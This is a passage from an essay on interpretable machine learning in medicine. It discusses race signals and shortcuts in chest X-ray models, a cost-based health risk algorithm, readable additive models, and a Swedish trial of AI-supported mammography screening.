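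Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a method closer to ablation. They took the activations of six general-purpose image models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from race, and retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder.

| Characteristic | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Loss in disease AUC after removal |
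|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Race was easy to predict from the activations but had little effect on the diagnoses. Removing it lowered diagnostic accuracy only slightly. The removal was incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from what remained with an AUC of 0.91, but race and sex were also the least important of five characteristics under a non-linear removal method. Diagnostic accuracy still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, which the researchers link to differences in how common the findings were in each group.

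The two studies are compatible because Yang's team trained whole networks for diagnosis and counted errors at a decision threshold, whereas Kim's team put simple classifiers on top of frozen models and measured how well the classifiers ranked patients. Some diagnostic models may therefore use race while others encode it without using it, so each model needs its own test.

Other shortcuts are easier to recognise, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that researchers have documented, including the hospital, the scanner's manufacturer, ink marks on skin and chest drains. Drains are used to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on them scores well on old records but misses patients who haven't been treated yet, a problem similar to the asthma one. To detect such shortcuts, *RoentMod* (2025) adds a single abnormality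 to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Its tests suggest that leading models for several diseases may use shortcuts.

A signal spread across an X-ray is harder to remove than a visible object such as a chest drain. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs, hoping to discard racial information but keep the signs of disease. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease barely changed. On images from the original hospital, cropping made no difference to race prediction, and the gap in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups grew slightly, though they call cropping an effective strategy.

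Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misdiagnosed all Black patients, radiologists couldn't tell from the images. A hospital could still find out by recording each patient's race and later diagnosis, then counting the errors in each group.

### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It compared the algorithm's risk scores with signs of patients' actual health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

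The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have the same illness. The first person's care costs $10,000 a year, and the second's costs $7,000 because that person has more trouble seeing a doctor. A perfect prediction of cost gives them scores of 10,000 and 7,000. If the cut-off for extra help is 8,000, only the first person gets it.

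The algorithm's fault was that it predicted the wrong metric, cost, and the remedy was to predict something closer to health. A readable formula that predicted cost equally well would have had the same fault, even without race among its inputs. To find this fault, the researchers needed the scores, the health records and the knowledge that the algorithm predicted cost, but they didn't need to examine its internal calculations.

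### The dispute over readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure, many different models are usually about equally accurate. A likely reason is that the columns leave out much of what determines the outcome, so once a model has captured the information they do contain, making it more complex does little to improve its accuracy. If Rudin is right, there is a good chance that at least one of these models is readable and, contrary to what many people assume, about as accurate as the rest.

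Caruana and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They also applied their method to hospital readmission, predicting which patients would return within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
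| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The additive model did slightly better than both on pneumonia and tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom roughly 470 probably died. With so few deaths, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise, but the ranking of the best models is still uncertain. That uncertainty does not weaken Rudin's argument, which depends only on a readable model being about as good as an unreadable one.

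The table doesn't include the neural networks from the 1990s. A talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states that the additive model matched the best of them on the pneumonia data. But the networks had led logistic regression by only 0.02 on that dataset. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the other dataset, where the gap was 0.09.

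The argument also doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for a particular problem, or that anyone will find it. In the 1990s, ordinary logistic regression was readable but less accurate, and the additive method that closed the gap came much later. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black-box models are sometimes much more accurate on particular datasets, though the interview includes no figures.

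Even very large models are sometimes called readable. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Lipton's warning about linear models with too many inputs applies to it. Caruana and colleagues deal with this by sorting the terms for each patient. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The sorted list helps explain one prediction, but it doesn't let a doctor check the whole model for errors like the asthma rule.

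Images are a harder case because no pixel means anything by itself. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and moving the patient slightly puts a different part of the body behind each one, so a separate risk curve for every pixel would be useless. The pneumonia model used X-rays only through a few findings already recorded as named columns, such as fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lobe. A network could produce those columns for an additive model, which would make the last step readable. The step from pixels to findings would remain opaque, and it could still depend on chest drains or on the traces of race in the image.

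### Outcome trials as a substitute for explanation

Caruana (2017) said in a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC is 0.95. Some ethicists reject this as a general rule. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also relied on plausible explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they believed this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On the ethicists' view, rejecting a more accurate model because people cannot understand it can lead to deaths, and regulators should treat models like drugs, approving each one for a specific use after comparing it with current practice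 and continuing to check it afterwards.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software sorted examinations into those that one radiologist would read and those that needed two. Researchers could measure how well this arrangement worked without explaining the software's internal calculations.

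| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the other two from the medical reference service epocrates. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, include those the previous screening missed, so their rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening. The trial aimed to show that the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading on this measure, and it succeeded. The method also reduced radiologists' reading workload.

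The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So screening with AI found roughly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would have appeared years later or never caused harm. But interval cancers in the AI group were less often large or invasive, which suggests a real benefit. The trial has not shown whether fewer women will die.

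The result applies to women screened in Sweden and to one version of one product, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies as Transpara 1.7.0. Yang's findings about X-ray models are a reason to repeat such tests elsewhere and to count errors by group. An average can hide a group for whom the software works badly, especially a small one.

The mammography trial was relatively safe because at least one radiologist still read every examination. The pneumonia project had also planned a trial, but its models would have helped decide which patients to send home. If a network had sent patients with asthma home, some might have died before the trial revealed the error. Testing the network on old records first would have been safe, but it would not have revealed the error because the patients with asthma in those records had received intensive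 care. When a mistake could be fatal and existing records can't reveal it, a readable model can help researchers decide whether a trial is safe enough to start.
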